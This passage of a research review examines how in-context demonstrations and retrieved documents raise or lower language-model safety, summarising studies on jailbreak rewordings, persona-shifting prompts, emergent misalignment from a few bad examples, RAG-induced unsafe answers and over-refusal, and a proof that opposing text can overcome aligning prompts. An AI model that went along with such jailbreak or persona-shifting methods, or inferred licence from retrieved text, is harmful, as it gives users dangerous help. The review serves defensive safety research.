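| Examples retrieved from 800,000 pairs | 3.98 | 2.17 |
| URIAL with three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 |
| URIAL with eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 |
| Preference-trained version | 4.10 | 5.00 |

Compared with plain fixed examples, retrieval raised helpfulness by 0.66 points and safety by only 0.20. The store may have had good matches for ordinary requests, while its closest matches for harmful ones were often on the right subject but did not show a refusal. This is more likely than a general failure to find relevant text, which would probably have left both scores low. Confirming it would require checking the examples retrieved for the 200 harmful requests.

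Expanding the URIAL prompt from three examples to eight supports the same conclusion. Lin and colleagues added one example each for mathematics, coding, poetry, a practical procedure and safety. Although only one of the new examples concerned safety, the safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97, almost level with the preference-trained model. For harmful requests, a few well-chosen examples seem to have helped more than hundreds of thousands of general ones.

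However, coverage was not the only difference between the set-ups, because the retrieval prompt also lacked URIAL's written instructions and restyled answers. A result for the larger Llama-2-70B suggests that these matter a great deal. That model scored 1.50 for safety with only a template and 4.88 with URIAL's instructions and a single example, about renewable energy. Because the prompt contained no example of a refusal, the instructions, the style of the answer or both must account for nearly all of the improvement.

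Zhao and colleagues found that the instructions hardly matter, but this does not settle the question, since neither their test nor their prompt involved refusals. The smaller Llama-2-7B may also depend more on seeing a refusal, but Lin and colleagues do not give a one-example score for it, so this can't be checked. Lin and colleagues conclude that well-written, stylistic examples work better than semantically relevant ones found by a search, which is true of the prompts they compared. Finding out why would require putting URIAL's instructions above the retrieved examples, rewriting the retrieved answers in URIAL's style, and measuring how much of the 2.12-point difference in safety remained.

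### Adding the missing examples

A more direct way to study coverage is to find a gap in a store and fill it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) did roughly this with adversarial wording in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*. They used three instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) and a store of 50,000 plainly worded harmful requests, each with a refusal. They then took three known methods of rewording harmful requests so that models fail to refuse them. For each method, they added 100 reworded requests with safe answers to the store and tested the models on another 100.

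The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the three models. The fixed examples are the same standard set of refusals for every request.

| Type of rewording | No examples | Fixed examples | Retrieved examples, after the additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language | 13.3 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Disguise as a different task | 58.3 | 20.3 | 9.7 |
| False setting | 53.4 | 40.8 | 20.4 |

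Fixed refusals worked well against translation and fairly well against disguised tasks, but much less well against the false setting. Chen and colleagues also tested the false setting with fixed refusals of requests disguised as a different task, and 42.5% of the harmful requests still succeeded. Demonstrating how to refuse one kind of rewording did not teach the models to refuse the other.

For two of the three recipes, once the store contained between 8 and 16 matching examples, nearly all of the search's top four results were of the right type, even among 50,000 others. Accuracy was lower for translated requests, which Chen and colleagues attribute to similar multilingual examples already in the store. The search can therefore find a few relevant examples in a large store, at least when new requests closely resemble them, as they did here because the test requests and the added examples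 came from the same recipes and shared much of their wording.

It is harder to tell how much of the drop from 40.8% to 20.4% came from the additions, because Chen and colleagues give no score for the 50,000 original examples alone. Part of the drop may come from refusals already in the store, or from the instruction to answer safely and ethically that opens their retrieval prompt.

Finding the right examples also does not guarantee that a model will follow them, and models evidently differ in how much they do. Against the false setting, Qwen complied with 42.9% of the harmful requests when it had no examples, 48.0% with the fixed ones and 32.6% with four retrieved ones. With three retrieved examples, it complied with 43.9%, no better than with none. Llama's compliance fell from 52.0% to 10.2% with the same store and search.

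Chen and colleagues' store also has the opposite gap, since it contains only harmful requests and refusals. Their algorithm has no similarity threshold, so it places four refusals in front of even an ordinary question. They checked whether this hurt performance on three standard tests. The average score rose from 64.4 to 68.0 in programming, fell from 70.3 to 69.1 in school mathematics, and stayed at 63.3 in a broad test of knowledge. These results are reassuring for requests that look nothing like the harmful ones, but they don't show what happens when a harmless question contains alarming words. Such a question would retrieve the closest refusals, and over-refusal is most likely in that case.

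Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how comprehensive the store is and may struggle with very unfamiliar patterns. Someone also has to notice a new kind of request before adding examples of it. Until then, the models have only whatever protection the old examples give.

### When similar examples help and when any will do

If even the nearest examples in the store are unlike the request, retrieving them may work little better than choosing examples at random. Meade, Gella and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Using In-Context Learning to Improve Dialogue Safety*, using toxic conversations in which a user makes an offensive remark and the model may agree with it or add to it. Their main models were from Meta's OPT family, released in 2022, and a current model would start from a much better baseline. The experiment's design is still useful because it varies how closely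 the test conversations resemble the stored examples, how examples are selected, and how many the store holds.

The store held about 42,000 conversations from the ProsocialDialog dataset, in which someone says something unsafe and the reply objects constructively. Meade and colleagues ran the in-domain test on 7,000 other conversations from the same dataset, and the out-of-domain test on 1,000 remarks from DiaSafety, a separate collection of remarks that tend to provoke unsafe replies. They selected up to ten demonstrations either at random, with BM25, or with an embedding model. A trained classifier then judged whether each reply was safe.

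Without demonstrations, the 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model gave safe replies to 62.9% of in-domain remarks and 57.8% of the out-of-domain remarks from DiaSafety, so the DiaSafety remarks were somewhat harder. Ten demonstrations chosen by the embedding model raised the DiaSafety figure to 77.6%, even though the demonstrations were written for a different collection of offensive remarks.

In-domain, both kinds of search beat random selection. Out of domain, the results varied more, and BM25 did not clearly beat random selection. Meade and colleagues suggest that this is because each DiaSafety item is a single remark, which gives a search less context to use. In their appendix, however, they report that every search method beat random selection in all settings, and that the embedding model did best. The two statements are hard to reconcile fully. The safest reading is that the embedding search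 kept some advantage out of domain, and that BM25's advantage was small or uncertain.

They also cut the store at random, from 42,304 conversations to 4,230 and then to 10. Even the store of ten reduced toxicity substantially. If a prompt has room for ten demonstrations, a store of ten gives every request the same examples, and only their order can change. Order made little difference in a separate test. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from showing the model any polite objection to an offensive remark.

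Two further tests support this. Ordinary conversations from another dataset also made replies safer, but generally by less than the safety demonstrations did, so the kind of answer mattered. Meade and colleagues then shuffled the safe replies among the demonstrations in a prompt, so that a reply might follow a remark it was not written for, and the model's own replies were no less safe. Shuffling all the lines, including the offensive remarks, reduced safety the most. The researchers infer that the models may need only surface patterns, such as a calm objection after an insult.

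This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues' finding that mismatched answers make a model worse than no demonstrations at all. The tasks explain much of the difference, because an objection to one racist remark is a passable reply to another, while the answer to one mathematics problem is useless for a different one. The shuffled replies also came from demonstrations that the search had selected as similar to the same remark. For safety, this suggests that a missing topic may do less harm than a missing kind of answer, as long as the same kind of answer is right for many topics. Such answers would not help with a request where the model has to work out whether to object at all.

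*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a newer paper on a different task, used a store of 4,219 examples of people's situations with suitable advice. Three retrieved examples raised ratings for truth and accountability by 0.40 and 0.30, while three random ones raised them by 0.20 and 0.16. Random examples therefore gave about half of the improvement, and the rest depended on the store having something close to the user's situation.

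Meade and colleagues also fine-tuned the same OPT model on safe replies. On DiaSafety, the fine-tuned model scored 74.2%, slightly below the 77.6% for retrieval. A second automated measure of toxicity reversed the order, with 94.5% for fine-tuning and 89.3% for retrieval. Human judges found a larger OPT model more constructive with demonstrations than without them in 56.7% of out-of-domain comparisons and less constructive in 14.4%. In-domain, the figures were 71.1% and 8.7%, so the benefit was smaller out-of-domain but still large.

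None of this was a severe shift. Both datasets consist of short, offensive remarks in English and call for much the same response. The conversations had at most two exchanges, and the researchers measured only toxicity. They point out that their measures can flag a reply that may be unsafe but cannot verify that a model is safe.

### Requests for tools that look harmless

Tool requests make coverage harder because their wording reveals less. Halloran notes that Llama 3 models refused requests for remote access to a computer containing words such as "hack" or "steal", but carried out the same requests without those words. An assistant that relies on alarming words then has no cue to refuse. RAG-Pref is meant to provide one by showing the model similar requests and how it should have handled them.

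Halloran built the data from about 34,000 entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, selecting those on running malicious code, gaining remote access and stealing credentials. GPT-4o identified which of these attacks someone could carry out with ten file-handling tools and wrote a friendly request for each one. Of the resulting 1,150 harmful requests, 1,035 went into the store and 115 into the test. Claude wrote another 1,035 benign requests for the store, in the voices of people such as system administrators and AI researchers.

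Each stored request has a preferred and a dispreferred response. For a harmful request, the preferred response is a refusal, and the dispreferred one is the series of tool calls that would carry out the request. For a benign request, the preferred response uses the right tool, and the dispreferred one uses its opposite, such as writing to a file instead of reading it.

For each new request, RAG-Pref puts the nearest items from both groups in the system prompt as examples to follow or avoid. *MCP Safety Training* (Halloran, 2025), an earlier version of this work, describes the groups more simply as benign requests and attacks.

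Halloran also gives a mathematical argument for including the dispreferred examples. Let X be the request, Y the model's answer, and Zʷ and Zˡ the retrieved preferred and dispreferred examples. Then

I(Y; Zʷ, Zˡ | X) = I(Y; Zʷ | X) + I(Y; Zˡ | X, Zʷ),

where I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The last term is what the dispreferred examples add. It is greater than zero whenever they change the probabilities of the model's answers at all, and Halloran assumes that they do.

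The formula does not show whether the change makes the answer safer, and it holds even if the retrieved examples have nothing to do with the request. On two benchmarks of general helpfulness, Halloran estimated that the dispreferred examples contributed between 0.07% and 0.68% of the total effect of retrieval. He attributes the small figure to the data used there, in which good and bad responses are often similar. The evidence for RAG-Pref is how often models refuse when tested.

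The table below shows how often each model refused the 115 harmful test requests, as a percentage averaged over ten answers per request. Halloran trained each model with DPO and with SafeDPO, a variant that also uses labels for safe and unsafe responses, and the table shows the better result of the two. All five models were already instruction-tuned or reasoning models, so the first column is their refusal rate as released.

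| Model | As released | Preference training | RAG-Pref | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32 | 47 | 63 | 75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 45 | 95 | 97 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 40 | 28 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 14 | 15 | 59 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 16 | 19 | 64 | 68 |

Retrieval did better than training on four of the five models, and on Llama-3.1-8B the difference was 50 percentage points. Training never raised a model's score above 47%. Both methods used the same examples, so extra information does not explain retrieval's advantage. Halloran describes retrieval as reminding the model, as it answers, of what it was taught in training. He also tried ten versions of the DPO objective on one model and much longer training on another, with little benefit. So the low scores are probably not due to one bad setting, though they are weaker evidence about other kinds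 of preference training.

Llama-3.2-1B is the exception. RAG-Pref alone took it only from 15% to 28%, and it needed training as well to reach 88%. In one of Halloran's examples, a user asks for a quick look at a program's logs, mentioning that they might contain "useful credential hints". The released model and the DPO-trained version offered to help. With RAG-Pref alone, the model hedged and then offered to search the files. It refused only when DPO and RAG-Pref were combined. A small model may make poor use of the right examples even when they are in its prompt, much as Qwen did in Chen and colleagues' test.

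In the 2025 version, Halloran tested an ordinary retrieval system whose store contained only the benign tool requests. He counted a harmful request as strictly refused if the model refused it in all ten attempts. Llama-3.1-8B strictly refused 23.8% of harmful requests with no retrieval, 73.4% with RAG-Pref, and roughly 2% with the benign store. The store covered the topic, since its requests used the same file tools, but every example showed a model doing as the user asked.

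In the 2025 version's headline result, Llama-3.1-8B with both DPO and RAG-Pref refused 97% of the time on average, but its strict rate, the share of requests it refused all ten times, was only 79.8%. For about one request in five, at least one of the ten answers was not a refusal. With RAG-Pref alone, the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 64.3% and had a strict rate of 19.3%. The strict rate is the more useful figure when a single successful request can give an intruder access to a computer.

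### Store and test from the same source

RAG-Pref's results show that retrieval can work very well when the store has close matches, but not what happens when it has none, because the store and the test came from one pipeline. Both used the same catalogue of vulnerabilities and were limited to the same ten tools, and GPT-4o wrote all the harmful requests. A test request about stealing credentials probably resembled several of the 1,035 in the store, in both phrasing and purpose. In the terms of Meade and colleagues' experiment, this is a small in-domain test.

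A harder test would leave a whole category of requests out of the store. A developer could fill the store with requests for remote access and malicious code, then test the model on requests to steal credentials. The developer could also have people write the test requests, or base them on tools that the store does not mention. Halloran plans to add network, cloud and database tools to the store. Testing the existing store on those tools first would give some idea of how far its influence extends.

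The effect on legitimate requests is also uncertain. In the 2026 version, Halloran did not test benign tool requests and relied on benchmarks of general helpfulness, where RAG-Pref mostly improved the scores. But those tests used different models and a different store of general preference data, so they cannot show whether a prompt full of file-system attacks makes a model refuse an administrator's ordinary requests.

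The 2025 version did test 171 benign tool requests, and the models accepted nearly all of them in every attempt. This is better evidence, but the judging method favoured that result. Halloran looked for an automated judge that would count every answer to the benign test requests as an acceptance, and rejected several that labelled some answers as refusals. The final judge used a second model to recheck benign requests that the first model had marked as refused every time, and harmful requests that it had marked as accepted every time. These rechecks could only improve the scores. Some of the original labels were no doubt wrong and reasonable to correct, but a judge chosen this way is likely to miss some real over-refusals.

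The benign requests, which Claude wrote as useful examples of each tool, also covered everyday uses and included no safety edge cases. In an edge case, an administrator who has lost a password may have a good reason to search the logs for credentials, or a developer may need to add a colleague's login key. RAG-Pref is most likely to wrongly refuse requests like these, because they would closely match the attacks in the store.

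Halloran leaves to future work adaptive attacks, in which the person making the request knows what the store contains. An attacker could look for a purpose that none of the examples cover, or word a harmful request so that its nearest neighbours on the preferred side are ordinary tasks with helpful answers. The search would still return k examples from each group. Ordinary users encounter a gap only if they happen to ask about it, but an attacker who finds one can use it repeatedly until the developer adds the missing examples.

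## Can examples and retrieved text make a model less safe?

A developer's demonstrations are often only part of the prompt, which may also contain web pages, company documents, earlier messages and other people's examples. The model processes all of it as one sequence of tokens. Markers can show who wrote each part, and training can teach the model to weight the parts differently. But in-context learning works on any examples in the prompt, whoever wrote them, so a page of bad answers may make another bad answer more likely, just as a page of polite refusals may encourage another refusal.

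### What a model infers from its context

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this process in terms of characters. In its initial training, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of speaker, including the helpful assistant. An example conversation is evidence about which kind of speaker is answering, because only some speakers would give that answer. The paper reviews experiments that found internal patterns for traits such as flattery. Training data, system prompts and examples in a prompt could all strengthen or weaken these patterns. Training and prompting may therefore act partly on the same patterns, although Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar idea a mathematical form, in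 which each example adds evidence for one kind of behaviour over another.

Examples that are harmless individually can together make a model less safe. In a LessWrong post, Berczi, Kim and colleagues describe filling a prompt with innocent biographical facts about a notorious dictator, such as his birthplace and taste in music. After about ten facts, Llama 3.3 70B began to answer as that person. Its average alignment score fell from about 92 to about 53 out of 100 on five unrelated questions, and from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38.

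Facts about German cities, Israeli dishes and the names of birds caused essentially no change in the model's character, even with 90 of them in the prompt. Berczi and colleagues conclude that facts change the model's character only if they point to one that is well represented in its training text. A filter that checks each example separately would miss the harm, because it comes from what the examples have in common.

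### Role prompts and task prompts

Safe demonstrations can also have unwanted effects, depending on the instructions around them. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two short system prompts. The role prompt told the model it was a safe, helpful and harmless assistant. The task prompt told it that its task was to give helpful, accurate and safe responses. Both told it to refuse harmful requests.

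To each prompt they added either three ordinary questions with answers, such as one about the capital of France, or three refusals of harmful requests. They took requests from four benchmarks (AdvBench, HarmBench, SG-Bench and XSTest) and disguised each one with six known methods for getting past a model's safeguards. For the 520 requests in AdvBench, this made 3,120 tests. Another model judged whether each response was safe. The table gives the percentage of safe responses on AdvBench for five models that had already had safety training:

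| Model | No system prompt | Role prompt | Role + ordinary examples | Role + refusals | Task prompt | Task + ordinary examples | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 97.7 | 92.7 | 83.0 | 92.8 |
| Pangu-Embedded-7B | 84.3 | 94.9 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 97.8 | 82.4 |
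| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | 52.0 | 90.8 | 85.8 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 72.5 | 61.5 |

Qwen-7B-Chat had the largest gain under the role prompt, where example refusals raised its safety score by 4.5 points, and the largest loss under the task prompt, where three harmless questions and answers lowered it by 21.2 points. That loss left the model slightly less safe than with no system prompt. The same thing happened to Llama-2-7B-Chat.

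Wang and colleagues conclude that examples help role prompts and harm task prompts. The evidence for the harm is stronger. Their average gains for the role prompt leave out the reasoning model, which got worse with every kind of example, while their average losses for the task prompt include it. In the table, the four other models gained an average of 1.4 points with ordinary examples and 2.2 points with refusals under the role prompt, and lost 7.0 and 6.9 points respectively under the task prompt.

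Across all four benchmarks and all five models, examples lowered the average by 0.6 and 0.9 points even under the role prompt, and by 3.0 and 4.0 points under the task prompt. Individual results varied widely. On HarmBench, adding examples to the task prompt lowered Qwen-7B-Chat from 94.9% to 80.7% but raised Qwen3-8B from 84.8% to 93.2%. Each prompt was also tested in only one wording, and the role prompt included an instruction about refusing, which is itself a kind of task. The difference between the prompts may therefore come from these wordings more than from roles and tasks in general.

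### Does diluted attention explain the difference?

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each earlier token should influence the next one. The model gives every earlier token i a score sᵢ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The share that goes to the instruction is

share = (sum of exp(sᵢ) over the instruction's tokens) / (sum of exp(sⱼ) over all tokens).

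Adding demonstrations increases the denominator without changing the numerator, so the instruction's share of attention falls. If all scores were equal, a 30-token instruction would get half of the attention in a 60-token prompt, but only a fifth after 90 tokens of examples were added.

This arithmetic is correct as long as the old scores stay the same, but it applies equally to both prompts, because a role description loses attention in the same way as a task instruction. Wang and colleagues reply that a role comes at the start, where models tend to pay most attention, while the examples push a task instruction towards the middle. However, they define a defended prompt as the system prompt followed by the examples and then the request, so the role and the task instruction both come first.

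A smaller share of attention also doesn't necessarily make a model less likely to follow an instruction. A model can give a short instruction very high attention scores, and a small share may be enough for it to comply. If the explanation is right, longer examples should also lower the task prompt's score more, and Wang and colleagues describe the refusals as longer than the ordinary examples. The refusals did lower the score more on average, but the ordinary examples lowered it more on Qwen-7B-Chat and Llama-2-7B-Chat, and raised it on Qwen3-8B.

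The proposed explanation for the gains under the role prompt is that safe answers are evidence that the assistant is safe. This is plausible for refusals but less so for ordinary examples such as the question about France, since a careless assistant would also say Paris. Yet ordinary examples helped Pangu slightly more than refusals did.

The paper presents its argument as theorems that the experiments validate, but its limitations section calls the explanations hypotheses. The researchers did not measure attention, and they always used three examples. The average results are consistent with diluted attention, but some results suggest it is not the only cause. A direct test would replace the examples with neutral text of the same length, or repeat the instruction after them. If length is the problem, neutral text should do as much damage as the examples, and repeating the instruction should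 undo most of it.

### Narrow bad examples and broad misbehaviour

The examples in that study all showed good behaviour, but bad examples can affect a model's behaviour far outside their own subject. Researchers first saw this in fine-tuning and named it emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to write insecure code in response to simple programming tasks and then expressed a desire to harm people.

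Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, found that a prompt can cause emergent misalignment without changing the model's weights. They gave models from four families (Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen) bad examples from one narrow area, followed by harmless questions on unrelated subjects. With 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the area. The effect appeared with as few as two examples. Larger models were typically more susceptible, and explicit reasoning did not reliably prevent the effect.

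Even the low end of this range matters, because the questions were harmless and users would have no reason to expect bad answers. Meade and colleagues found the reverse with offensive remarks, where a few examples of polite objections improved replies to other kinds of remarks. In both cases, the behaviour in the examples carried over to requests that the examples did not cover. If a developer fills a demonstration store with old conversations, a small cluster of bad answers on one subject could therefore affect answers on other subjects, especially since a similarity search is likely to retrieve several of the bad answers together.

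Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between a model's safety objectives and its tendency to follow the context. Misaligned answers became less common when they told models to put safety first, and more common when they told models to put the context first. The increase is more informative, because the instruction to follow the context did not ask for harm, whereas a decrease after a safety instruction would fit almost any explanation.

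The idea of characters offers a compatible explanation. Writing insecure code without being asked suggests that a person is careless or malicious, while writing it on request suggests only that they follow instructions. Marks and colleagues report that fine-tuning on such code no longer causes broad misalignment when the requests explicitly ask for it. This evidence comes from training rather than prompting, but it gives some reason to label bad examples clearly when a prompt has to include them, as Halloran's RAG-Pref does with the responses to avoid.

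### Mixing harmless and harmful demonstrations

A long context often contains both good and bad examples. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, varied the two separately. Every demonstration showed an assistant doing what the user asked, but the request was harmless in the benign demonstrations and harmful in the others. They tested four models on 1,404 new harmful requests, using two random selections of demonstrations for each.

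With the total number of demonstrations fixed, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B generally complied more often as the share of harmful ones rose. Both kinds of demonstration would have had the same effect if these models had learned only that the assistant always complies. GPT-OSS-20B rarely complied under any mixture.

To isolate the effect of the benign demonstrations, Dai and Patel fitted the equation

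log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ log(H + 1) + β₂ log(B + 1),

where P is the probability that the model complies with a harmful request, H is the number of harmful demonstrations and B is the number of benign ones. A negative β₂ means that benign demonstrations make the model safer, and a positive one means that they make it less safe. The last column below converts β₂ into the effect of adding 31 benign demonstrations on the odds of compliance, P / (1 − P), taking the logarithms as natural ones.

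| Model | β₂ | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | Multiplied by 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | Multiplied by 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, finished model | −0.012 | No clear effect |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | Multiplied by 1.12 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, after supervised fine-tuning only | +0.092 | Multiplied by 1.38 |

Ordinary helpful conversations roughly halved the odds for Gemma and Llama, even though most were unrelated to safety. Dai and Patel suggest that such conversations reinforce the character of a helpful and harmless assistant. For GPT-OSS, they raised the odds slightly.

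This seems to conflict with Halloran's finding that a store of benign tool requests made Llama-3.1-8B refuse harmful ones much less reliably. The most likely reason is that Halloran's benign examples used the same file tools as the harmful requests and so showed the model how to carry them out, whereas the conversations here were about other things. These conversations also had harmful demonstrations to counteract, which Halloran's store did not contain.

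After supervised fine-tuning, benign demonstrations made OLMo more likely to comply with harmful requests. After preference optimization with DPO, that effect was no longer detectable, and it did not return in the last stage of training. DPO thus seems to have prevented the harm from benign examples, but harmful examples still raised compliance in the finished model. Dai and Patel could compare training stages only for OLMo, because most developers do not release intermediate versions.

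The order of the demonstrations also mattered, and those closest to the request had the most influence. Reordering the same demonstrations changed compliance by about 35 points for Gemma, 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo. A safety demonstration at the top of a long prompt may therefore have less influence than the most recent text.

The models also differed in what they copied. When the example answers all began with "Answer:", Llama used that opening in 86.9% of its refusals. Gemma's refusals hardly ever kept a formulaic opening from the examples. A model can evidently copy the style of its examples without copying their behaviour, so a change in style is poor evidence of a change in behaviour.

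### Safe documents and unsafe answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program adds documents to the prompt for the model to use as sources. Companies use it to give a model current or private information. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested whether basing answers on a trustworthy source makes them safer, using 5,592 harmful questions and eleven models. For each question, a BM25 search picked five paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and the prompt included an instruction to answer only from them. A safety classifier then evaluated the answers.

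Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly less safely with the documents. Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. The obvious explanation is that Wikipedia supplied the dangerous information, so An and colleagues had two models check the documents and counted a set as unsafe if both flagged any one of its five paragraphs. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers in each situation for seven of the models:

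| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Zephyr | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |

Unsafe documents did more harm than safe ones, but they were so rare that 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came when the retrieved documents were safe. Zephyr and Gemma became slightly safer with safe documents. Zephyr already gave unsafe answers to more than a third of the questions without documents. Gemma was bad at using documents and refused 22.2% of a set of harmless questions even though the documents contained the answers.

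An and colleagues examined a sample of these cases and found that models sometimes used safe material for a harmful purpose. Given a document on how to counter climate change denial, one model wrote a misleading speech in favour of denial. Models also sometimes added dangerous details from their own knowledge, despite the instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that relevant documents make a topic look acceptable, and that summarising sources is too unlike the situations in safety training for that training to carry over, but they did not test either idea. The instruction to answer from the documents may also be partly responsible, because the models did not receive it when they answered without documents.

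### The topic, the answer or the length

Adding Wikipedia paragraphs makes the prompt longer, moves its subject closer to the harmful request, and may supply the answer. To separate these effects, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) compared four conditions in *RAG-Safety-Bench*: no documents, random harmless documents, documents on the topic that lack the answer, and documents that include the answer. They tested five open models on 346 harmful questions and counted a response as unsafe if at least two of three automated judges flagged it.

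All five models were least safe when the documents contained the answer. They were safer with random documents than with none, which is strong evidence that length alone did not cause the drop in safety. Part of this safety is superficial, though, because models often declined on the grounds that the documents did not contain the information. Such refusals might disappear once a document did contain it.

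With documents on the topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral were about as safe as they were without documents, or safer, and Phi was slightly less safe. Only Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly more harmful. In one case, it refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. When it was given documents on the subject, it said that they lacked the information and then gave instructions from its own knowledge.

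Indira Saravanan and Fraser also measured how often responses matched the specific harmful answer in Wikipedia. Qwen's responses did so 15.9% of the time without documents, 17.3% with documents on the topic and 82.9% with the answer included. Documents on the topic barely raised the match rate, but the judges flagged many more responses, so Qwen was probably adding other harmful material rather than finding the expected answer more often.

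These results support An and colleagues' finding for one of five models, and the choice of questions may explain some of the difference. RAG-Safety-Bench contains factual questions and leaves out requests to write harmful content or give specialised legal or medical advice. The speech on climate change is a writing task of the kind it leaves out, and a document can be useful for such a task without containing an answer. The two studies also used different versions of Llama.

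In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) found a larger effect with real web pages. Even pages that warned against a harmful activity raised compliance with requests for help with it by an average of 25% compared with no retrieval. The effect was strongest when the page was closely related to the request. According to Nawal and colleagues, the harmful content came from the models, not the pages. Four of their eight models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, which also did badly with related documents in RAG-Safety-Bench, so the average may overstate the risk for other families.

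The way a page entered the prompt also affected how safely models responded. Responses averaged 2.66 on a scale from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance) when the model had to fetch a page and answer the harmful request in one step. The average was 2.47 when the text was already in the prompt, and 2.44 when the model fetched the page first and received the request afterwards. Nawal and colleagues think that starting a combined task commits a model to finishing it. Separating the steps is easy, but it improves safety only modestly.

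Retrieved text can also cause over-refusal. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct legitimate questions along with documents that were sometimes harmful. Harmless documents hardly affected how often the model refused, but placing one harmful document between two harmless ones doubled the rate. When all the documents were harmful, going from three to seven added roughly 20–25% more refusals. An and colleagues found that the same model answered harmful questions more often when its documents were safe. In both studies, the documents affected a decision that should have depended mainly on the user's request.

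## How much opposing text can an aligning prompt withstand?

An aligning prompt has a fixed length, but the text after it can keep growing. Some of that text is ordinary conversation, which may dilute the prompt's influence. Some opposes the prompt, either because a user wants different behaviour or because earlier replies set a bad example. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, some finite amount of opposing text is always enough to overcome the prompt. Their proof relies on a Bayesian account of in-context learning.

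### The prompt as evidence

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) gave an early statement of this account. Training text comes from many kinds of source, and a model predicts the next word better if it can tell which kind of document it is continuing. Call each underlying pattern a concept, c. Given a prompt x, the probability of a continuation y is then an average over concepts:

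p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) p(c | x), where p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) p(c).

Here p(c) is the concept's prior probability, the probability it has before the model receives any prompt. A prompt shifts probability towards the concepts most likely to have produced it, while the network's weights stay fixed. Wang and colleagues used the same idea to explain why example refusals can strengthen a role prompt.

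With only two concepts, one for good behaviour and one for bad, the rule becomes addition:

log odds of bad behaviour after x = log odds before x + log [p(x | bad) / p(x | good)].

The last term is the prompt's evidence for the bad concept, measured in nats (natural-log units). A sentence that is 2.7 times as likely under the bad concept as under the good one adds one nat. A sentence equally likely under both adds nothing, and a polite refusal subtracts some.

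Bigelow and colleagues tested this on three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model up to 128 examples of a character saying which statements it agreed with, then measured how likely the model was to answer as that character. The probability rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, which is the S-shaped curve that adding up evidence should produce. For Llama-3.1-8B, the fitted formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with held-out results. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take before the model was more likely than not to answer as the character.

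### Why the protection is finite

Wolf and colleagues write the model's distribution over text as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the prior weight of the first. They imagine scoring every sentence from −1 to +1 on some behaviour, such as politeness, and require P₋ to have a negative average score whatever the prompt.

The proof also needs a distinguishability condition. However much text P₋ has already produced, its next sentence must on average favour P₋ over P₊ by more than some fixed amount, β nats. Opposing text therefore never stops supplying evidence. Without an aligning prompt, some opposing text of

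(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences will bring the model's behaviour to within ε of the ill-behaved component's level. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about 6.9/β sentences.

An aligning prompt of length |s₀| adds roughly (β′/β)|s₀| sentences, plus a smaller term for random variation, to the length of opposing text sufficient to misalign the model. Here β′ is an upper limit on how strongly each sentence of the aligning prompt favours good behaviour. Doubling the prompt's length roughly doubles this added protection, but no fixed prompt gives unlimited protection. These lengths are upper limits, so less opposing text may be enough.

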